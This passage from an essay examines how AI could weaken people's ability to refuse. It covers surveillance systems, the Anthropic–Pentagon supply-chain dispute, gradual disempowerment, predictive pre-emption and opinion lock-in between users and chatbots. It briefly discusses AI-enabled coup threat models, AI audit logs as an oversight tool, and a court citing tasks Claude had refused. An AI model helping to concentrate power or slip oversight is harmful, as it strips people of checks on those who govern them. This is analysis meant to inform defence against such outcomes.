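Governments often find new uses for a system after building it, which is known as function creep. Moscow offered metro passengers Sfera, a facial-recognition system, as a quicker and easier way to pay, so people who might have objected to a system for catching protesters had less reason to object. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, according to Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. Some people who had protested before reported that the police arrested them ahead of major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a protest.

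Governments can also buy information that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and data brokers sell it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not believe it needed a warrant to buy such data. A judge can refuse to issue a warrant and a phone company can object to one, but a broker has little reason to refuse a sale because selling data is its business.

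Even powers that everyone understands to be temporary may last. The economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of how American government grew. In a war or depression the government takes on new powers, and afterwards it gives up only some of them. On an imaginary scale, its power might rise from 10 to 30 during a crisis and then fall only to 18, where the next crisis would start. Higgs thought this happens partly because people get used to the new powers and change their minds about what a government should do. Laws passed in one crisis also remain available in the next. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to stop trade with wartime enemies.

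The ratchet is a tendency, and governments sometimes give powers up. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 for the war and abolished them in 1952. The US Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015. It is also hard to separate the growth in government that crises caused from growth that would have happened anyway as societies became richer and more urban.

The British case shows how refusal can help to undo a wartime power. Officials kept finding uses for identity cards after the war, and the police routinely asked motorists for them. In 1950 a driver named Clarence Willcock refused to show his. He lost in court, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for the routine demands, and the government scrapped the cards in 1952. A roadside camera that identified drivers by their faces would not have needed Willcock's cooperation, so he could not have refused and the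 practice would not have come before a judge through his case.

### Safeguards that exist only on paper

A government can also keep a check in name after it has stopped working. Sania and colleagues looked for such cases in six AI systems:

| System | Where | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Policing |
| Live facial-recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects |
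| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud |
| Lavender | Israel and Gaza | Identifying militants |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Policing |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments |

The researchers gathered official statements, procurement notices, audits, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism, mostly in July and August 2025. They followed each system through ten stages, from the idea through procurement and testing to its current state. They looked for features that helped with any of six authoritarian practices, such as arresting people in advance or weakening oversight. One of the six was the "symbolic safeguard", a procedure that makes a system look accountable without constraining it.

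Lavender is the gravest example. The Israeli military stated that analysts check whether each person the system identifies is a lawful target. Investigative reports that the study cites found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each case and checked only that the target was male, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If those reports are accurate, analysts could formally refuse a recommendation but had no time to find a reason to. Police searches of the Flock camera database have a milder version of this problem. Officers must record a reason for each search, but many enter reasons so vague that an auditor cannot tell a proper search from an improper one.

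Democracies and autocracies shared many of the harmful features, including pooled data from separate agencies and legal exemptions for the police. The researchers conclude that type of government does not fully explain the risk, but Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes a difference. Advance arrests and control of information appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a concern in those from the United States and Israel. This makes sense, since a government that doesn't have to answer to courts or voters has less need to appear restrained.

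Oversight did work in one case. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck before relying on it and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others and performed worse than the existing process. City officials then shut it down, the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. It was fairly easy to give up because it offered no clear benefit and no security service depended on it.

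The six cases that Sania and colleagues studied help show how a safeguard can become a formality, but they cannot show how often safeguards fail. The researchers chose systems that were already controversial enough to leave a public record. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices and left features that prevent them for later work. They also acknowledge large gaps in the evidence, especially about how the systems were designed and tested.

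### A supplier that refused

Companies can refuse too, as Anthropic did in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using its model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms or directly see how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

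Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March the Pentagon formally designated it a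 supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin also noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

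On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks the model had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. They rejected the company's free speech and due process claims.

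Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but the government needed only one victory to keep Anthropic out of much defence work. In April the appeals court had already declined to suspend the designation while the case went on, weighing one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

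Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that on 18 November the government urged the court not to, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

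### Should a company decide how an army uses its product?

The government argues that elected leaders, not a company's managers, should decide within the law how the armed forces fight, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. One of its officials said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a think tank that supports the administration's position, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

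This argument is serious, and the literature on AI-enabled coups gives it some support. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that company executives, as well as presidents, could seize power. If every army ran on a few firms' models, and those firms could shut off any use they disapproved of, their managers would hold a great deal of power that nobody had voted to give them.

But Anthropic had much less control than this. Its limits were promises in a contract that it could not enforce, and it accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The government could also decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, as Anthropic's lawyer said at a hearing in May, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. The dispute in court was about the penalties the Pentagon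 added.

"All lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it seems if nobody can challenge whether a use is lawful. After *Clapper*, people who suspect secret surveillance may be unable to get a court to rule on it, which leaves the government's own lawyers to decide. A supplier's terms might then be one of the few outside limits, but they are a poor substitute for a court because the supplier may not know about the surveillance either.

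One company's refusal achieves little if its competitors will agree to what it refused. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Barak writes in Windows on Theory that OpenAI's contract also prohibits domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data, and the use of its models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. He adds that it is too soon to declare victory, because the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater".

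Companies face the same problem as the people in Granovetter's square, who wait to see how many others will act. If several suppliers insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have to accept them or do without the best models. But if the first company to insist suffers heavy penalties, the others have more reason to keep quiet. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

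### Officials who block elected governments

Officials sometimes refuse to help a leader break the law, but they can also refuse to let a legitimate government enforce it. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas defied a federal court by using the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock. The students got in because soldiers obeyed President Eisenhower when he took command of the Guard and sent in the army. Soldiers who overthrow an elected government are also refusing to obey.

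South Korea saw both kinds of refusal within five weeks. On 3 January 2025, after the National Assembly had impeached Yoon, investigators came to his residence with an arrest warrant. His security service blocked them for hours, and they did not arrest him until 15 January. AI guards that followed the law would have let investigators take him into custody on the first day.

Won admires the officers who refused in December but thinks it is usually undesirable for junior officials to question their orders. If government staff carried out only the policies they liked, elections would be pointless. A defender of automation could therefore argue that obedient machines would strengthen democracy, because voters would more reliably get what they voted for.

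That would be true as long as the people giving orders had won a fair election and would leave after losing one. The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily people can correct them. A government that meets unjustified resistance can dismiss the officials, go to court or send other troops, as Eisenhower did. This can take years and do serious harm, as it did to black children in the South. But if nobody resists a leader who is closing the parliament, there may be no later election or court that could reverse it. This is a reason to keep some people who can refuse in the positions a coup would need, such as command of troops and control of the airspace, even if this is less efficient. It is a much weaker reason to let every clerk in a licensing office refuse.

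The details of the December refusals also make them easier to defend. Colonel Kim asked for a reason and did not get one, and the military lawyers cited the constitution. They delayed the operation without trying to take power themselves, and the elected assembly voted within hours. Officials who refuse on legal grounds and then leave the decision to a court or parliament take much less control away from voters than officials who make policy.

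### AI systems that keep records

AI may also make officials' conduct easier to check. Despite its concern about coups, Forethought thinks AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people. They write out their reasoning and automatically create records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. For example, if a colonel claimed to have misheard an order, investigators could check a log for exactly what the order was and when it arrived.

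In Yoon's trial, the court acquitted a retired colonel and a senior police official because prosecutors lacked evidence that the two had known of the plan to subvert the constitution and agreed to it. A full record of their instructions might have proved their guilt or cleared their names. Leaders might also be deterred from giving illegal orders if they expected someone independent to read the records.

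But the records have to reach such a person. Forethought notes that contracts often bar AI companies from keeping data from government use, that much of this work is secret, and that legislatures often lack the access and staff to examine it. Every search of the Flock database left a record, but the entries were so vague that auditors could hardly use them. Records also arrive too late if the crime succeeds. If Yoon's troops had cleared the assembly that night, he would have controlled the logs, including the name of every officer who had hesitated.

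## Can refusal disappear without repression?

A government could permit public gatherings, strikes and a free press and still never face a serious refusal. Its people might have nothing left to withhold that anyone needs, services might deal with their grievances before they voiced them, or they might come to want exactly what they have. None of these cases would require police threats, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a plot of land would help someone who cannot afford to quit a job, but not someone who has never thought of quitting.

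### When a strike costs the employer nothing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because they needed them. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay, and they usually have the money because they work for pay too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. People also steer these institutions by voting or boycotting, but the paper suggests that the need for human labour may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy without it.

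AI could remove the need in stages:

1. AI does a job as well as a person for less money, and firms that keep their human workers lose business to firms that don't.
2. Workers receive a shrinking share of income, so they also have less to spend as customers.
3. Strikes and boycotts lose their force, because employers can replace the strikers and companies depend less on ordinary customers.
4. The government collects most of its taxes from the profits of AI, and machines replace many of its officials and soldiers.
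5. Ignoring the public becomes cheaper, while companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying against any attempt to reverse it.

A strike puts less pressure on an employer who can replace the workers with machines. Suppose each of 100 warehouse workers earns 120 a day and brings in 200. If they strike and the employer cannot replace them, the employer loses 80 a day for each worker, or 8,000 in all. If a machine can do each worker's job for 130 a day, the employer loses only the extra 10 per worker, or 1,000. If the machine costs 120, the employer loses nothing. The workers still have a legal right to strike, and nobody has to break up the picket line.

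For governments, the nearest existing example is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues say that people in such states take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money may do more to stop democracy from developing than to end it where it already exists. Norway is only a partial test, though, since its government still taxes wages and its economy still needs workers.

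People who already have the vote could use it to tax the owners of AI or to become owners themselves. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich this way while their share of economic power shrinks, but they worry that nothing would force a government to keep honouring the vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites share power because the poor could otherwise hurt them, and people whose work nobody needs have lost one way to do that. Still, a government would have to take the vote away or find a way around it, so losing leverage as workers doesn't automatically end democracy.

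Timing may be the harder problem. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path, inspired by economists' simulations, on which wages rise, then collapse before machines can do every task. Workers on this path would have the least reason to strike while a strike would still work. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition between firms and between countries to put anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

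*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. A wave of strikes or a change of government could interrupt that progress. However, people would have to act before they lost most of their wages, and the early rise in wages would make them less likely to do so.

### An income that someone else can stop

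A refusal has force only if somebody minds, but the person refusing must also have the means to refuse. The philosopher Karl Widerquist builds a theory of freedom around this second condition. *Why we demand an unconditional basic income* (Widerquist, 2011) defines freedom as the effective power, rather than the merely nominal right, to accept or refuse active cooperation with other willing people. Most adults may legally turn down any job, but governments, businesses and other people own nearly all the land and resources, so those without property have to work for somebody to eat. For early humans, Widerquist writes, "The Earth was their exit option," since they could hunt and gather without anyone's permission.

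Widerquist (2013) illustrates the point with a parable in *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income*. A student drives past a small casino in the Nevada desert. Its games are unfair, but anyone who dislikes them can stay away. Twenty years later the casino covers the whole state, and the student can't eat or sleep anywhere without the owners' permission. Each owner truthfully says that the student may leave that particular casino, but nobody takes responsibility for there being nowhere else to go.

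Widerquist's remedy is an unconditional basic income that covers everyone's needs. It would let a worker leave an unacceptable job, and a parent leave a spouse who controls the family's money. Critics object that people who take the income without working exploit those who produce it. Widerquist replies that the income compensates people for resources that others have claimed, and that its recipients do their part by respecting those claims.

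In an economy run by machines, a basic income would let people refuse a job, but nobody would lose anything when they did, and they would depend on whoever paid the income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by taxes on its citizens depends on their work, while one that hands out wealth produced by AI gains economic leverage over them. A law might call the income unconditional, but a government that needed nothing from the recipients would lose little by adding conditions. According to a review published by the Basic Income Earth Network, Widerquist's book treats people who rely on state benefits as unfree, like those who rely on an employer.

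Widerquist accepts that direct access to resources could in principle protect people's ability to refuse, though he thinks cash works best in a modern market economy. The case for giving people land, or a personal share in the machines, is stronger once the government no longer needs its people. A government can stop cash payments by changing one budget, but to seize property it would have to take it from millions of owners.

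Living apart from the system is less promising. Bertram (2026), in *Into the darkness?*, observes that people who went off the grid would lose modern medicine, which many need to survive. States also now claim all the land where escaped slaves and other fugitives might once have founded communities.

### Grievances settled before anyone voices them

People with plenty of leverage may never use it if something always heads off their complaints. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, says that technology firms turn records of people's behaviour into predictions and sell those predictions to businesses that want to know what customers will do next. She says competition to make better predictions then led the firms to influence the behaviour itself, with subtle cues, rewards and punishments.

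Zuboff thinks this takes away a "right to the future tense", people's ability to project themselves into the future and so make it a meaningful part of the present. Someone who resolves to leave a job next spring is exercising this ability. Suppose the employer's software detects the resolution in January and arranges a small bonus in February. The worker stays, and may never learn that the bonus was meant to prevent them from leaving.

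People can contest only what they can see. *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff's chapter on unequal knowledge, describes Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who had lost his home to foreclosure. Years after he had settled the matter, a Google search for his name still returned the notice. He could see the link, so he could complain about it, and in 2014 the European Union's highest court upheld his "right to be forgotten". In the interview, Zuboff also mentions people whose breathing machines secretly sent data to health insurers. They could not complain about this until journalists reported it.

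The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy extends this concern from companies to government. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics* (2020), she defines algorithmic governmentality as governing the social world by processing large data sets instead of through politics, law and social norms. It directs people's attention and rearranges their surroundings, and it relies more on warnings than on prohibitions or obligations.

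In *The Digital Regime of Truth* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2016), a discussion with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, Rouvroy distinguishes prevention from what she calls pre-emption. Prevention acts on the causes of an event, while pre-emption changes the surroundings so that the event can or cannot happen, without anyone needing to know its causes. One of her examples is Amazon's patent on sending out goods before the customer has finished ordering them. As with Rich's car that brakes itself at a red light, nobody can break the rule and then challenge it in court, and Rouvroy adds that the rule is no longer even explicit.

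Anticipation can be entirely welcome. If a landlord's sensors detect a failing boiler and an engineer repairs it before the flats get cold, the tenants lose nothing worth keeping. But suppose the landlord overcharges 100 tenants by 50 a month each, and software identifies the four most likely to organise a rent strike. The landlord offers each a discount of 100 a month, which costs 400 and protects 5,000 of overcharging. Nobody has threatened the four, and they are better off. The other 96 keep overpaying and never find out how many of their neighbours would have joined a strike.

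Repairing the boiler removes the cause of the complaint for everyone, while the discounts only placate the people who would have complained. A government could similarly offer benefits to a troublesome region or profession. In Granovetter's terms, it would be buying off the first movers instead of arresting them.

Stiegler calls these processes self-destructive and thinks they can only lead to failure, and he adds that people invent the future through failures and accidents. Rouvroy agrees that some things escape the data, including plans that nobody has yet carried out. These are reasons to doubt that prediction will ever be complete, but the landlord does not need it to be, because finding most of the organisers may be enough in most years.

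A better reason for doubt is that steering may be weak. Zuboff gives no measure in the interview of how strongly the cues affect people, and a cue that affects which shoes someone buys may not affect whether they join a strike. But if the cues do work, people may welcome them. Bertram thinks most people have proved perfectly happy to give up privacy as long as algorithms get better at giving them what they want.

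### People designed to approve

Rulers have often had reason to fear people who hide their dislike, because a shock can bring it into the open. Sincere approval would remove that reason. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that a dictatorship after AGI would more likely rest on sincere approval than on fear. He expects most new beings to be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and thinks sufficiently advanced technology would probably let people choose their biological children's preferences too. A regime could then design its population to endorse it, and would not need to watch citizens it knew would never rebel.

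The argument requires a ruler to be almost certain of every citizen's loyalty. A ruler who was 99.9 per cent sure of each of 10 million citizens would still expect 10,000 to be disloyal, and would probably keep monitoring everyone. Nobody can yet choose a child's political opinions, and AI developers cannot reliably give their systems exactly the preferences they intend. The disappearance of refusal without repression is therefore a possibility to guard against, but it is much more speculative than the loss of wages.

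Refusal can disappear without a dictator. MacAskill compares moral progress to the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress also depends on children who reject some of their parents' views, well-meaning parents could end it by ensuring that their children agreed with them. Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent. A party loyalist could choose to prefer the party irrevocably, and a community might press its members to make their hatred of racism unshakeable. Hating racism is good, but people who could not reconsider that value might also be unable to correct a mistaken idea of what counts as racist.

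### Beliefs that circulate between people and AI

AI may already be shaping beliefs without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that language models learn opinions from their users, repeat them with added authority, then learn them again from users who have become more confident. Eventually a whole population could settle on a false belief that new evidence would hardly change.

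In the mathematical model, one AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, whose estimate draws on everyone's opinions. People mistakenly treat the AI as an independent source, so when it repeats their own view back to them, they count the same evidence twice.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. If the AI becomes more confident by one unit, each of the N − 1 people gains λ₂ units, and together they return (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units to the AI. If this product is below 1, the feedback fades and everyone converges on the truth. If it is above 1, the feedback grows and they almost certainly do not. At 1.1, one unit of confidence grows to nearly 14,000 after 100 trips around the loop, so early errors overwhelm later measurements.

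With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for the false belief to take hold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and that would happen only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users.

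The researchers then simulated the process, using GPT-4.1 Nano to play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, opinions became less diverse and converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began around 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. Copies of one language model may also agree with each other more readily than people do.

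Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They sorted the concepts in these conversations into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and counted users' messages as diverse if two concepts picked at random tended to be far apart in the tree.

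Over time, diversity fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there was no consistent overall decline. The results were clearer when a new version replaced an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three updates with enough data. The researchers also followed the most active 1 per cent of users to check whether individuals had changed. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

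Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may have changed what they used the chatbot for without changing what they believed. For example, someone who stops asking about religion may still doubt it. The study is a reason to run randomised experiments, which the researchers recommend, but it does not show that a population has locked in a belief.

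### Does it matter if everyone is content?

If the income arrives, the services work well and everyone approves, then on Thomas Hobbes's view nobody has lost any freedom, because people are free to choose when the option they prefer is open to them. Isaiah Berlin thought that every option has to be open, including those a person doesn't want. Otherwise prisoners could free themselves by learning to like prison. John Danaher, in IEET's *Freedom*, gives the example of a prisoner who adapts to the warden's preferences.

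Philip Pettit goes further in *The instability of freedom as noninterference*. He argues that people are free only if every door is open and nobody has the power to close one. He calls this condition non-domination, and Berlin's weaker condition non-interference. If a doorkeeper's goodwill were enough, people could make themselves free by flattering the doorkeeper, which seems absurd.

A government that pays everyone generously, and could stop without losing anything, interferes with nobody, but it dominates all of its people if they cannot control it. They have reason to avoid annoying it even if it has never cut off a payment. If voters could still remove the government, it could make the same payments without dominating them.

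A defender of helpful services can reply that a benefit is not domination if people accept it freely and can give it up. Someone who hires a housekeeper to restock the fridge is not dominated by the housekeeper, because the employer can dismiss them. This is a good reply, and it applies to much of what AI services do. It holds only if the recipient can end the arrangement and the provider cannot use the threat of ending it as leverage.

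The reply is weaker when leaving is legal but very hard. Zuboff points out that people now need the internet to deal with the tax office or a doctor, so they can hardly avoid companies that collect their data. The reply also fails if people do not know what they have accepted. The four tenants could have turned down their discounts, but they did not know the discounts were meant to keep a rent strike from starting, and the other 96 tenants had no offer to turn down.

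Pettit's test is less useful for judging the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, because the loop may have no doorkeeper. Every user could check the facts or stop using the AI. If the population converges on a false belief, the objection is that its members are wrong and too confident to notice. If it converges on a value, there may be no fact for them to be wrong about. They would still lose contact with people who live by other values, though some of them might reasonably not mind.

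Designed preferences are the hardest case for the defender's reply. A right to cancel is useless to people whose designers made sure they would never want to cancel. Ordinary upbringing shapes preferences too, and Kulveit and colleagues note that the modern Western attachment to individual freedom is a product of culture. But parents have never been able to guarantee the result, and their children have often grown up to disagree with them. People designed to approve of their leader would still approve if the leader halved their rations. Their contentment is very poor evidence that the arrangement is good, because they would be just as content with a bad one.

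## What has surveillance done to dissent so far?

Governments that fear protest watch for it, because they cannot yet design people to approve of them. China's police and other security agencies have bought facial recognition from more than a thousand companies, East Germany's secret police recruited informers among people's friends and colleagues, and Iran has put up cameras to catch women who do not cover their hair. Surveillance seems to reduce ordinary protest and help police arrest activists. But all three countries had mass protests while these systems were running, and Iran's government survived the largest of its protests only by killing thousands of people.

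### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The strongest evidence that AI suppresses protest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts for purchases from companies that make facial recognition. Police and other security agencies made 28,023 of these purchases, including one in Heilongjiang province for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

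Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests the police were reacting to protests they had failed to prevent. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Sharp argued that detailed control requires many helpers, but these departments seem to have needed fewer helpers.

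Because the police buy the technology where people protest, places with a lot of it might have more protests than other places even if it works. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot choose. Extreme weather can cause hardship that people blame on officials, and weather also affects how easily protesters and police can move around. The researchers took three steps:

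1. They started with 18 daily weather measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical method to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. One of the best predictors was thunder on a day when people were protesting elsewhere in China.
2. They added up the predictions for each prefecture and quarter, to show where and when the weather favoured unrest.
3. They tested whether favourable weather led to less unrest in prefectures where the police had already accumulated more facial recognition.

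Facial recognition weakened the effect of favourable weather on unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable than usual raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more facial recognition, the same weather raised it by only 0.69, or 25% less. A standard deviation of unrest is about 18 events per quarter, so the extra facial recognition prevented about 4 of 17 additional events. The reduction was more than half where the police had accumulated both facial recognition and cameras. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, presumably because a recording is much less useful if the police can't tell who is in it.

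Good local government does not seem to explain the result. If well-run places simply bought more technology of every kind and had calmer residents, facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks should have had the same effect, but its effect was small and not statistically significant. Places with more past unrest did not respond differently to the weather, and accounting for police hiring left the result nearly unchanged.

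These checks cannot rule out every other explanation. A police force that bought facial recognition might also have recruited informers in the same months, and the estimate would then include the informers' effect. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with any reduction from almost nothing to about half. News reports may miss protests that the authorities censor. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has not generally censored news of local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

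The study mainly shows that facial recognition made outbreaks smaller when conditions favoured them, not that it reduced unrest overall. In average weather, prefectures with more facial recognition had almost exactly as much unrest as others, and those with more of both facial recognition and cameras had somewhat more. The police may have bought the equipment because they expected trouble, which would hide some of its effect on unrest. Smaller outbreaks still matter for lock-in, because a government that can survive a bad quarter is harder to remove.

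Beraja and colleagues think that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Companies that won a police contract after a period of unrest produced about 49 per cent more software within two years, including software for ordinary businesses, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys tools to suppress protest may therefore also be funding the development of better ones.

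### Arrests in place of benefits

A government that does not know who its most committed opponents are can try to keep everybody fairly content, for example by spending more on welfare. If it can identify those opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) tested this theory on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police system that links population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner buys a ticket to Beijing, the system notifies the local police, who send officers to stop the trip.

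Police completed the system earlier in some places than in others, so Xu could compare how counties changed. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and 280 finished later. After 2005, counties in the early group spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. The second phase brought street cameras to about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. On average, pilot counties then each arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties did. The average for all counties was 0.13 a year.

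Xu describes this as almost a doubling. That is only about 60 more arrests a year across all the pilot counties, although the database of prisoners misses many cases. A small number of arrests could still prevent a lot of protest if the people arrested would have been the first to act, like the instigator in Granovetter's square.

Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in counties with the system. After the first phase, a typical county with the system spent about 29 million yuan more on security than it otherwise would have, about 31 million less on welfare and about 10 million less on agriculture. The shortfall in benefits was roughly 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so the counties were not just moving money from one budget to the other. Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies something similar, because in it the elite gives money to the poor only while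 it fears them.

The landlord in the last section kept tenants quiet by giving discounts to likely organisers. Xu expects dictatorships to prefer arresting them, because committed opponents are expensive to satisfy and might take the money and organise anyway. If so, better information about individuals would usually lead to more repression, at least under governments that face few legal limits on arrests.

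Some of Xu's evidence is less convincing. Grain output in counties with the new cameras was 4.7 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Xu interprets this as a sign of reduced public investment, but some of those counties may have been losing farmland to new buildings. Xu also measured what governments did but did not test whether people protested less as a result.

By 2017 the pilot counties were arresting no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that the police may already have imprisoned most dissidents, or that dissidents may have learned to hide. The surveillance would have succeeded in the first case and begun to fail in the second, but the data cannot show which happened.

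### Do people resist being watched?

Xu found in a later study, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), that both digital and in-person surveillance deter people in China from taking part in politics. Surveillance could also provoke the dissent it is supposed to prevent. But digital surveillance is less intrusive because it does not involve questioning people's neighbours, and Xu concludes that governments can expand it quickly without meeting much resistance.

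This tolerance may have limits. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that people weigh a system's risks against its benefits. In two survey experiments with more than 2,000 Chinese respondents, they examined how acceptance depends on how intrusive a measure is and whether people know that the state intends to use it for control.

People may also get used to surveillance and start to ignore it. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring at first makes people follow everyday rules more carefully, because they watch themselves and one another. The effect then fades as they learn how likely the authorities are to act on a violation. A government could slow this process by punishing more violations, but it would then lose the advantage of controlling people with little enforcement.

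### What the Stasi left behind

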